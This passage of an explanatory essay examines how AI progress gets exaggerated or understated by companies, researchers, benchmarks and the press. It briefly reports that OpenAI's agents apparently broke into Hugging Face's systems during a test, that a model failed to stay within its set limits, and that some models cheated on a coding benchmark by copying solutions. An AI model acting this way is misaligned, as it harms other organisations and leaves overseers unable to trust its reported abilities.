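| VP ≠ VNP, a limit on which algebraic expressions computers can evaluate efficiently (November) | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Three checking programs accepted Anthropic's formal proof; no full human review on record |
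| Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^2.25 steps at best (November) | OpenAI | The Lean proof covers only methods without division; no independent review announced |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers (November) | Anthropic | Researchers verified it within days, according to 72news.ru |

These claims have fared much better than the one about Erdős problems. Anyone who dismissed them all because of that embarrassment would have missed one of the year's largest advances. But the claims don't show how useful the results will be in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct applications of the October results (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*), but he expects people who understand the new ideas to find some. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) warns that none of the computer science claims settles P versus NP,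 the field's most famous problem.

### AI washing

AI washing means overstating how much AI a product uses or what it can do. Customers and investors sometimes need a regulator to correct such claims. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that mislead investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against those that mislead consumers. All five companies in the table settled.

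| Company | Regulator and year of settlement | What it claimed | What the regulator said was true | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | SEC, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
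| Presto Automation, a restaurant supplier | SEC, 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine; an order against further violations |
| DoNotPay, a legal service | FTC, 2025 | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | It had never tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 |
| Workado, a software company | FTC, 2025 | It detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53% in an independent test | No fine; an order to stop unsupported claims |

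The penalties are much smaller than the sums companies can raise with a successful story. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand, and that the actual automation rate was effectively zero.

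Each case concerned an existing product, so investigators could check the claim against it. A forecast of AGI is harder to prosecute. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong, although it can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. An executive who says "we expect AGI within a few years" is giving an opinion about the future, using a term with no agreed definition. A prosecutor would have to show that the executive didn't believe it or hid something important.

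A 1995 law helps protect listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with suitable warnings. It doesn't cover a company's first public share sale, so Anthropic had good reason to be more careful in its prospectus than its staff might be in an interview. When a prospectus and an interview differ, the prospectus is usually the better guide to what the company is prepared to defend.

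### Are warnings of danger advertising?

A company that says its product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Critics objected that OpenAI was winning publicity for a danger it hadn't demonstrated, while preventing other researchers from checking. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

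The warning may still have been sincere, because nobody had much experience with such models and waiting nine months had little downside. But anyone who took the warning as a measure of GPT-2's power would have overestimated the model.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that warnings of human extinction work much like promises of abundance, because both make AGI seem inevitable and present its developers as the people who must manage it. Altman has warned of AI's dangers while backing Worldcoin, a business that offers an identity system for a world full of AI. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to consider requiring licenses for powerful models, a rule that large companies can meet more easily than small ones. More recently, two days before it began offering GPT-6 Astra to customers, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

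These examples show that a company can benefit from warning about a danger, but the danger may still be real, just as burglary is a real risk even though lock makers profit from it.

The incidents of 2026 are harder to explain as advertising. In July the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it during a test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI did not choose when the break-in was first disclosed or control all the evidence, and a US senator opened an investigation into the company.

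Some companies and researchers also gave something up when they warned about AI. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That left the company with one fewer product to sell, which makes advertising a less likely motive. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone.

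Shelving the release did OpenAI only limited harm. A day after the news broke, the company was reported to be seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so investors were apparently not frightened away. Releasing a model that might break into other companies' computers could also have cost OpenAI more than withholding it. But a company that withholds a model to avoid lawsuits must still believe that the model can do real damage, and that belief is what matters to someone judging the model's abilities. The charge that warnings are advertising is therefore stronger against warnings of a distant catastrophe, which companies lose little by making, than against a specific incident that outsiders have investigated.

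### What company staff know

The people with the strongest motives to exaggerate AI progress also have access to systems that nobody else can use. OpenAI's model produced its written Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, but the public didn't hear of it until 26 October. For nearly seven weeks, an employee who told a friend that AI was about to transform mathematical physics might have seemed to be promoting the company, even though they had better evidence than any outside critic.

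AI company staff have the greatest advantage over outsiders when predicting the next few months, because they may already have seen the models that will be released. Their advantage is much smaller for a question such as when AI will do most human work, which also depends on research nobody has done yet and on how other industries respond. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a confident employee has seen an unreleased result, owns a lot of shares, or both.

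## How do researchers' incentives distort the record of progress?

Readers tend to trust a paper more than a company's announcement, because university researchers usually own no shares in the companies whose systems they write about, and other experts review their papers. But researchers also compete for publications, jobs and money, and they can distort the record without being dishonest, by doing more of what their field rewards.

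### What the field rewards

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argue that reviewers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, highly value technical novelty. This gives researchers a reason to present a simple improvement as a complicated new method. Busy reviewers can also easily recognise a record benchmark score, so researchers may keep adjusting their own method until it sets a record, and put less effort into adjusting the older methods they compare it with.

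AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, which review each paper quickly and in a single round. If reviewers reject a flawed paper with strong results, its authors can submit it unchanged to the next conference, so reviewers may decide they might as well accept it. Citations don't correct the problem. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites earlier research which found that scientists tend to cite non-replicable findings more often than replicable ones.

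Press coverage can help researchers raise money. Lipton, who has worked with investors, says they sometimes fund a start-up on the basis of one paper and are sometimes drawn to research that has been in the news. AI companies also pay far more than universities and own most of the computers that can train a large model. A researcher who hopes for a job, free computing time or early access to a new model therefore has a reason not to annoy the company offering it. It is hard to know how much criticism this prevents, because there is no record of the papers researchers decided not to write.

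### Four faults in machine-learning papers

Lipton and Steinhardt describe four common faults, using examples from their own papers and from well-known researchers so as not to single out students.

Researchers often present speculation as explanation. When researchers introduced batch normalisation, a technique that helps neural networks train, they said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". They didn't define the term precisely enough for anyone to test the claim, and later work suggested the explanation might be wrong. By then, other papers were repeating it as a well-known fact.

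Authors also fail to identify which of their changes produced an improvement. The usual check is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the score again. Gábor Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of improvements credited to new network designs and found that better tuning explained them. With equally careful tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Anyone who had counted each of those papers as an invention would have overestimated how fast the field was producing new ideas.

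"Mathiness" means using mathematics to impress rather than clarify. Early in Lipton's doctorate, a more experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method of training neural networks, contained a theorem about simpler problems than the ones Adam was meant for. The proof turned out to be wrong, but Adam still works well.

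Misleading language probably does the most harm to timeline judgements. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but researchers began to use the phrase for predicting answers on particular datasets. Danqi Chen and colleagues studied one such dataset, based on news articles, and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73 percent of the questions. Only 2 percent required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A high score on this dataset was a real result, but it showed much less than the phrase "reading comprehension" suggested.

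These examples don't show how common the faults are, and Lipton and Steinhardt say they only suspect that the problem is growing. They also give an example of a real advance that was badly explained. A 2012 paper on ImageNet helped start the boom in neural networks. It combined several techniques without ablation studies, and some of those techniques later proved unnecessary, but its main result was right and very important.

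### Promotional language

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "novel", "innovative" and "outstanding", appeared in the abstracts of 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024, across 23 fields. Relative to abstract length, the rate rose in every field. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science has now overtaken it.

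The rise accelerated in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. To see whether AI tools were involved, Cunningham and colleagues listed 300 words that are unusually common in AI-written abstracts, such as "delve" and "meticulous". In each of four fields, they compared the quarter of recent papers that used these words most with the quarter that used them least. The top quarter also used about 30 percent more promotional words than the bottom quarter.

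Language models may be adding the praise, or people who like to promote their work may also be more willing to let a model write it up. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Computer scientists have adopted AI writing tools especially quickly, so part of their lead may reflect how they now write abstracts rather than how ambitious their claims are.

A word count also can't show whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The list includes "significant", "robust" and "first", which often have plain technical meanings. But the study gives readers a reason to pay less attention to the adjectives in an abstract than they might have in 2000.

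### The "Sparks" paper

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft Research posted a preprint of about 150 pages, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and the team had used an early version of the model for months. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

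In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Microsoft researchers mostly gave GPT-4 unusual tasks and described its answers, because they assumed that it might have seen any existing benchmark during training. They called this approach "somewhat subjective and informal". They asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. It produced a crude but recognisable animal, and when they deleted the code for the horn, it put a new one in the right place. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

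The paper also reported failures openly. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it got only 58 percent of single-digit problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right. It did far better when it wrote out the steps. Bubeck and colleagues suggested that the model had trouble planning ahead because it produced its answer one word at a time.

Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the same model because OpenAI had trained the public version further to make it safer. Bubeck later said this training made the model's unicorn drawings worse. OpenAI also didn't disclose the training data, so outsiders couldn't check how new the tasks were to the model. The paper's striking conversations showed what the model could do at least once, but not how often it would succeed.

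Bubeck and colleagues' claim about GPT-4's breadth has held up fairly well. The public version could also attempt a wide range of tasks, and Morris and colleagues counted the chatbots of 2023 as an early form of AGI. But GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which suggests that "incomplete" was an important qualification, and the paper's title left it out. The trouble with arithmetic turned out to be largely fixable. GPT-5, which can work through a problem before answering, got full marks for mathematics. Bubeck and colleagues were broadly right about what GPT-4 could do, but in 2023 other scientists had to take much of it on trust.

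### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a program gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use, which usually makes its score too high. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study in which a program predicted which patients had high blood pressure using records of whether they took drugs for it. A program can score well this way without helping a doctor diagnose a new patient.

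Other kinds of leakage are harder to notice. Suppose a researcher labels ten patients "ill" or "healthy" by tossing a coin, then collects 10,000 random yes-or-no measurements of each. A single measurement has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about ten measurements will match perfectly by luck. If the researcher chooses those ten and only then sets aside five patients as a test, a program that uses them will predict all five labels correctly, but only about half the labels of new patients. The researcher should have set the test patients aside before choosing the measurements.

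In 2022 Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 20 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage errors, affecting 329 papers in total. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), gives the total as 294. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

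These totals don't show what share of all papers have leakage, because nobody drew a random sample. One review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648. A neuroimaging review found problems in 18 of 122 papers, while a review of satellite imaging found them in all 17. The errors are also hard to count. The 2022 version counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, but the running list counts 16. But most reviewers read the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some leakage.

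Kapoor and Narayanan also looked closely at political science research on predicting civil wars. Four papers had claimed that complex machine-learning programs did this much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex programs did not do substantially better. They say nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

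A flawed paper can be cited many times before anyone finds the flaw. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in Nature that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered its data leakage.

Most of these papers use AI as a tool in another science, so they exaggerate how useful it is there more than how fast it is improving. But the same mistake can spoil the benchmarks that measure AI's own progress.

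### How SWE-bench Verified stopped working

A benchmark can become less informative if models saw its questions or answers during training, a problem called contamination. It can also become less informative as scores rise, because a larger share of the tasks that models still fail are faulty. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that users or developers reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 existing tasks and kept 500.

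By early 2026 progress on the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the audited tasks were so flawed that they would be extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person or model.

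In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the hidden tests could be passed only with a particular solution. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions, so a model that fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the instructions. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

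The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If these tasks were impossible and all the others were fair, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. A model that scored 80.9 percent could therefore have been much closer to the maximum than it seemed.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, worth about six points. One of them needed an option called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't clearly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software had gained this option around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Google's model did so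 for one task when given only the task's ID number.

The audit shows that small differences between high scores had become nearly meaningless, but it doesn't show that the earlier, much larger gains were fake. OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it questioned, so it wasn't a neutral auditor, but it published examples that others can check. Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, had also underestimated the faults, calling the error rate "relatively low" and estimating it at 5–10 percent. Its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed".

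### The retreat from SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark, expecting "a clearer signal" (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, starting before OpenAI recommended it.

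In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of every task that found 15 to 24 percent unsolvable.

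The best model scored 80.3 percent even though about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. One reason is that some faults make a task too easy. The engineers found that for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying the solution from a project's history of changes.

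Even sound tests leave out things that matter to programmers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of them. The maintainers covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but their standard is closer to what an employer cares about.

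The way researchers run a benchmark can also make models look worse than they are. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its harness for SWE-bench Verified and gave models more room to work. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed.

### Underclaiming

Researchers also understate progress. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021) calls this underclaiming and says that researchers often do it in reaction to hype. Bowman was then at New York University and later joined Anthropic, but much of his evidence comes from papers that anyone can look up.

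One of his examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test. The best program they studied fell from 81 points on the original test to 39 on the harder version. By 2019 a newer program scored 89 on the original test and 69 on the harder version. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

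Bowman then took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference, all on the abilities and weaknesses of language models. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. The sample was small, and the delay at a later conference was about two years. But the delay mattered, because BERT did slightly worse than chance on a test of common sense, while a newer model that researchers could have studied in almost the same way scored 96 percent.

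The delay often has innocent causes. Careful analysis takes time, and reproducing an earlier result requires the model that produced it. But a paper published in late 2026 with the same delay would be about GPT-4. Readers who compare GPT-4's weaknesses with the newest models' successes may doubt those successes, even though the weaknesses belong to an older generation of models.

Researchers can also understate a model's ability by choosing questions it gets wrong. If people keep writing questions until they have 100 that the model fails, it will score zero on those 100, however good it is overall. These questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but the score doesn't measure how common those weaknesses are.

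*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and reported that their accuracy eventually collapsed to zero. Critics pointed out that one puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat for three, has no solution for six or more pairs, so no model could have solved it. Another puzzle required 32,767 moves at one of its larger sizes, too many for the models to write out. The models also failed at smaller sizes, so the paper did find a real weakness, but some of its most dramatic results came from the test's design.

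Some critics may play down a system's abilities to discourage harmful uses. Bowman thinks this backfires. A company that sees a program working well will stop believing researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings, such as those about racial bias.

Researchers can also build careers on scepticism. Someone known for exposing AI's failures gets invitations and readers by exposing more of them, and would lose some standing by saying that an old criticism no longer applies. Bowman doesn't measure this effect, and such a researcher may be sincere, but the pressure is the same kind that leads other researchers to oversell.

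Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state which kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately applies this rule only to failures. Developers usually check that a new model can still do what the old one did, but nobody has the same reason to retest an old failure, so it can stay in the literature long after newer models have overcome it.

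## How do news and social media change a claim on its way to the public?

Researchers argue about outdated failures and faulty benchmarks in papers that few other people read. Most of the public learns about AI from a news story, or from somebody's post about one. By then several people have shortened the original claim, and its conditions are easy to cut because they are rarely exciting.

### From press release to shared post

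A claim usually starts in a paper or a set of test results. A press officer turns it into a press release, and at universities the scientists normally approve it. A reporter writes a story from the release, and a sub-editor writes the headline. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) points out that the headline writer is one step further from the press release than the reporter.

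The press release may leave out the weaknesses of the method, and the story may leave out other research on the subject. A headline has little room for "may" or "in a simulation". Readers who share the link often have not opened it. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links, and estimated that people had shared about three-quarters of the links without clicking. Some may have read the article elsewhere, but many had probably seen only the headline and picture.

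Even a press release about AI hype can misstate its source. In a study of British news, 33 percent of the unique sources in stories about AI came from industry, according to Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The press release, Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), made a different claim, that a third of the articles were "based on industry sources". An article that quotes an executive, a professor and a minister takes a third of its sources from industry, but it isn't necessarily based on what the executive said. The press release's figure may not be an exaggeration, since more than a third of the articles could have quoted somebody from industry.

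### What is already in the press release

Much of the exaggeration in science news is there before a journalist sees the story, though scientists often blame journalists for it. The best evidence comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Of the relevant press releases, 40 percent gave stronger advice than the paper did, 33 percent claimed cause and effect from mere correlations, and 36 percent drew conclusions about people from studies of animals, cells or simulations.

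Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it didn't.

| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, accurate release | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, accurate release |
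|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals or cells to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The 2011 figures imply that roughly 70 to 86 percent of the exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed a press release that was already exaggerated. In the second study, exaggerated advice in press releases was no longer linked to exaggerated advice in news stories, perhaps because the measure was poor. For example, if a study associated chocolate with less disease and a reporter sensibly warned readers not to eat too much, the researchers had to count the warning as exaggerated advice.

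Both studies were observational, so the researchers recorded what press offices and newspapers did without intervening. Such studies can show that exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other, because something in the paper itself might lead a press officer and a reporter to the same exaggeration independently.

Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether the wording of press releases affects headlines. They took 312 health press releases from nine press offices and, for about half of them, chosen at random, suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of cases for these releases, compared with 52 percent for the others. The effect was small partly because many of the other releases were already cautious and press offices rejected some of the suggestions.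 When the researchers grouped the releases by their actual wording, the gap was much larger, 60 percent to 32 percent, but that comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence that the wording caused the difference.

In the trial, the cautious press releases got as much coverage as the others, and neither observational study found a clear benefit from exaggerating. But Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

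None of these health studies concerned AI, so they can't tell us how much AI companies exaggerate. An AI company may announce a result without a peer-reviewed paper, so researchers would often have nothing to compare the press release with, and the company has more money at stake than a university does. Still, the studies give a reason to read the announcement before blaming the newspaper. In 1958, for example, Rosenblatt's own promises about the perceptron were nearly as bold as the headlines.

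### Why newsrooms repeat claims

Advertisers pay for attention, and a story about a machine that might take your job gets more of it than one about a program that sorts invoices slightly better. Readers can cancel their subscription to a newspaper that keeps misleading them, which should reward accuracy, but few can tell when a story about AI is wrong. Social media users have a similar incentive to newspapers, since startling posts bring them followers. Brooks wonders whether expert opinion and peer-reviewed papers can have any effect against "the search for clicks".

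Checking a claim also takes time. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to compare one paper with its press release and news stories, even though they compared only the wording. Finding out whether an AI system does what its maker claims could take weeks, and a reporter may have only an afternoon. J. Scott Brennen, who led the British study of AI news, told the Oxford Martin School that media companies had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting. In Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane complains that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said".

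AI companies also decide who sees a new model early. They can offer a reporter an interview or a trial if the reporter agrees not to publish before a set time. This can make the story more accurate if the reporter has time to use the model and is allowed to consult outsiders. But a reporter who declines will publish after everyone else, and one who writes a hostile story may not be invited next time. OpenAI's call about its Navier–Stokes result, for instance, gave reporters a story before any outsider could check it.

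Reporters sometimes catch exaggerations. STAT exposed the problems with Watson for Oncology, and Bloomberg got Google to explain how it had made the Gemini video. Both stories also drew readers, so the desire for attention can motivate reporters to scrutinize claims when there is a scandal to find.

### What studies of AI coverage have found

Researchers usually study news coverage by collecting articles and recording features such as the topic, the tone and the people quoted. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots. Industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as universities and six times as many as government. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles.

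Six years later, the New York Times relied on industry even more, although the comparison is rough. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 percent of the people the newspaper quoted in a sample of AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The paper doesn't give the number of articles in the sample. Reporters called some company employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". A story about a company's product naturally quotes the company, but this is a problem when nobody else in the story is in a position to disagree.

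News coverage of AI was mostly optimistic for a long time, as its industry sources might lead us to expect. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid raters assessed each paragraph. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the period, while the share mentioning loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The ratings were fairly subjective, since raters agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic.

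Other researchers have also since changed this finding. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites the study as evidence that coverage moved from "largely optimistic" to more critical. Fast and Horvitz did find that particular worries grew, but coverage remained more optimistic than pessimistic throughout.

Newer evidence on tone is more mixed. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to label the tone and moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33 percent of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. Cautionary morals were also 15 percentage points more common in the North American articles than in the others.

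This at least partly reflects the general tone of North American news rather than special alarm about AI. Piper and Pearman also labelled 4,000 articles that weren't mainly about AI, and about 41 percent of the North American ones were negative, a higher share than among North American articles about AI. After Piper and Pearman allowed for the general difference in tone, the gap in cautionary lessons fell to 5 points.

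News coverage seems to have kept relying on industry until at least early 2024, but its tone is no longer cheerful everywhere. Neither the sourcing nor the tone shows whether a story is accurate, because an executive can be right and a frightening article can exaggerate what AI can do as much as an enthusiastic one. The amount of coverage doesn't show accuracy either. JRC (2025), a report by the European Commission's research centre, counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, nearly 7,000 a month, but articles that repeat the same announcement add no evidence for it.

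Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) drew *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* from over 50 articles in five publications, and explain it in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. The misleading practices they list include treating company spokespeople as neutral, hiding limitations at the end, ignoring human labour, and giving a figure such as "90% accuracy" without explaining how it was measured.

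In 2019, the New York Times ran a feature about Bakpax, a tool for marking schoolwork. Nearly all its sources were company spokespeople, and it played down the work teachers did to prepare the assignments. Bakpax closed in May 2022. A CNN story was headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The underlying study had found that fewer than 1 percent of the papers on AI diagnostic tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the story called this the real message.

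Kapoor and Narayanan didn't choose the articles at random, so their list can't show how common each pitfall is. It also predates ChatGPT by two months, and some of its advice is out of date. They warn reporters against describing AI as acting without human supervision. That was sensible for marking software, but a reporter who followed it when covering the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have left out the main fact, that the agents acted without supervision.

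### The chatbots that Facebook "shut down"

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about programs that bargain in English. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for getting valuable items.

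The reward did not depend on good English, and when both programs kept learning from each other, their messages turned into repetitions such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they let only one program learn while the other stayed fixed, which kept the language closer to English. In the paper, this is a detail of the training method.

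In mid-July Fast Company ran a story headlined "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" By the end of the month, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had stopped the programs because of what they had done. The Independent reported in its headline that Facebook had shut down "robots" after they started talking in their own language, though the experiment had no robots. Some versions suggested that the researchers had panicked.

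Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He explained that programs often develop their own codes when they have no reason to keep to English, and that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI. The messages really had drifted away from English, but the stories replaced an ordinary reason for changing the training with fear, which made a problem with a bargaining program look like a sign that machines were escaping control.

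Most of the alarming stories also left out a more interesting result, which was harder to fit in a headline. The programs sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so that they could give it up later as a concession, although nobody had programmed them to do this. This was better evidence of unexpected ability than the broken English.

### The "95% of AI pilots fail" headline

Eight years later, a similar process exaggerated a failure. In July 2025 NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, released *The GenAI Divide*, a report on how companies use generative AI. On 18 August a Fortune headline said that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Technology shares fell the next day, and many news reports blamed the study, although Sam Altman had also just said that investors were overexcited about AI.

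The NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these was a random sample of companies. The researchers described their figures as "directionally accurate" because the figures came from interviews rather than company accounts. A task-specific tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had clearly improved productivity or profits. The table shows what share of organisations reached each stage.

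| Type of AI | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Used it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The famous 95 percent comes from the second row, and it includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20 percent that did, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate among pilots was 75 percent. For general-purpose models, four in five organisations that ran a pilot went on to use them successfully, although the report says these models mainly help individual workers rather than raise profits.

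NANDA's researchers share the blame with the headline writers, because they claimed in their summary that 95 percent of organisations were "getting zero return", which is more than their interviews could support. A company that can't measure a return after a few months may have gained nothing, or it may have saved time that doesn't yet appear in its accounts. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommends agents that remember and adapt to fix the failures it describes. This overlap doesn't make the findings false, but few of the stories that cited "MIT" mentioned it.

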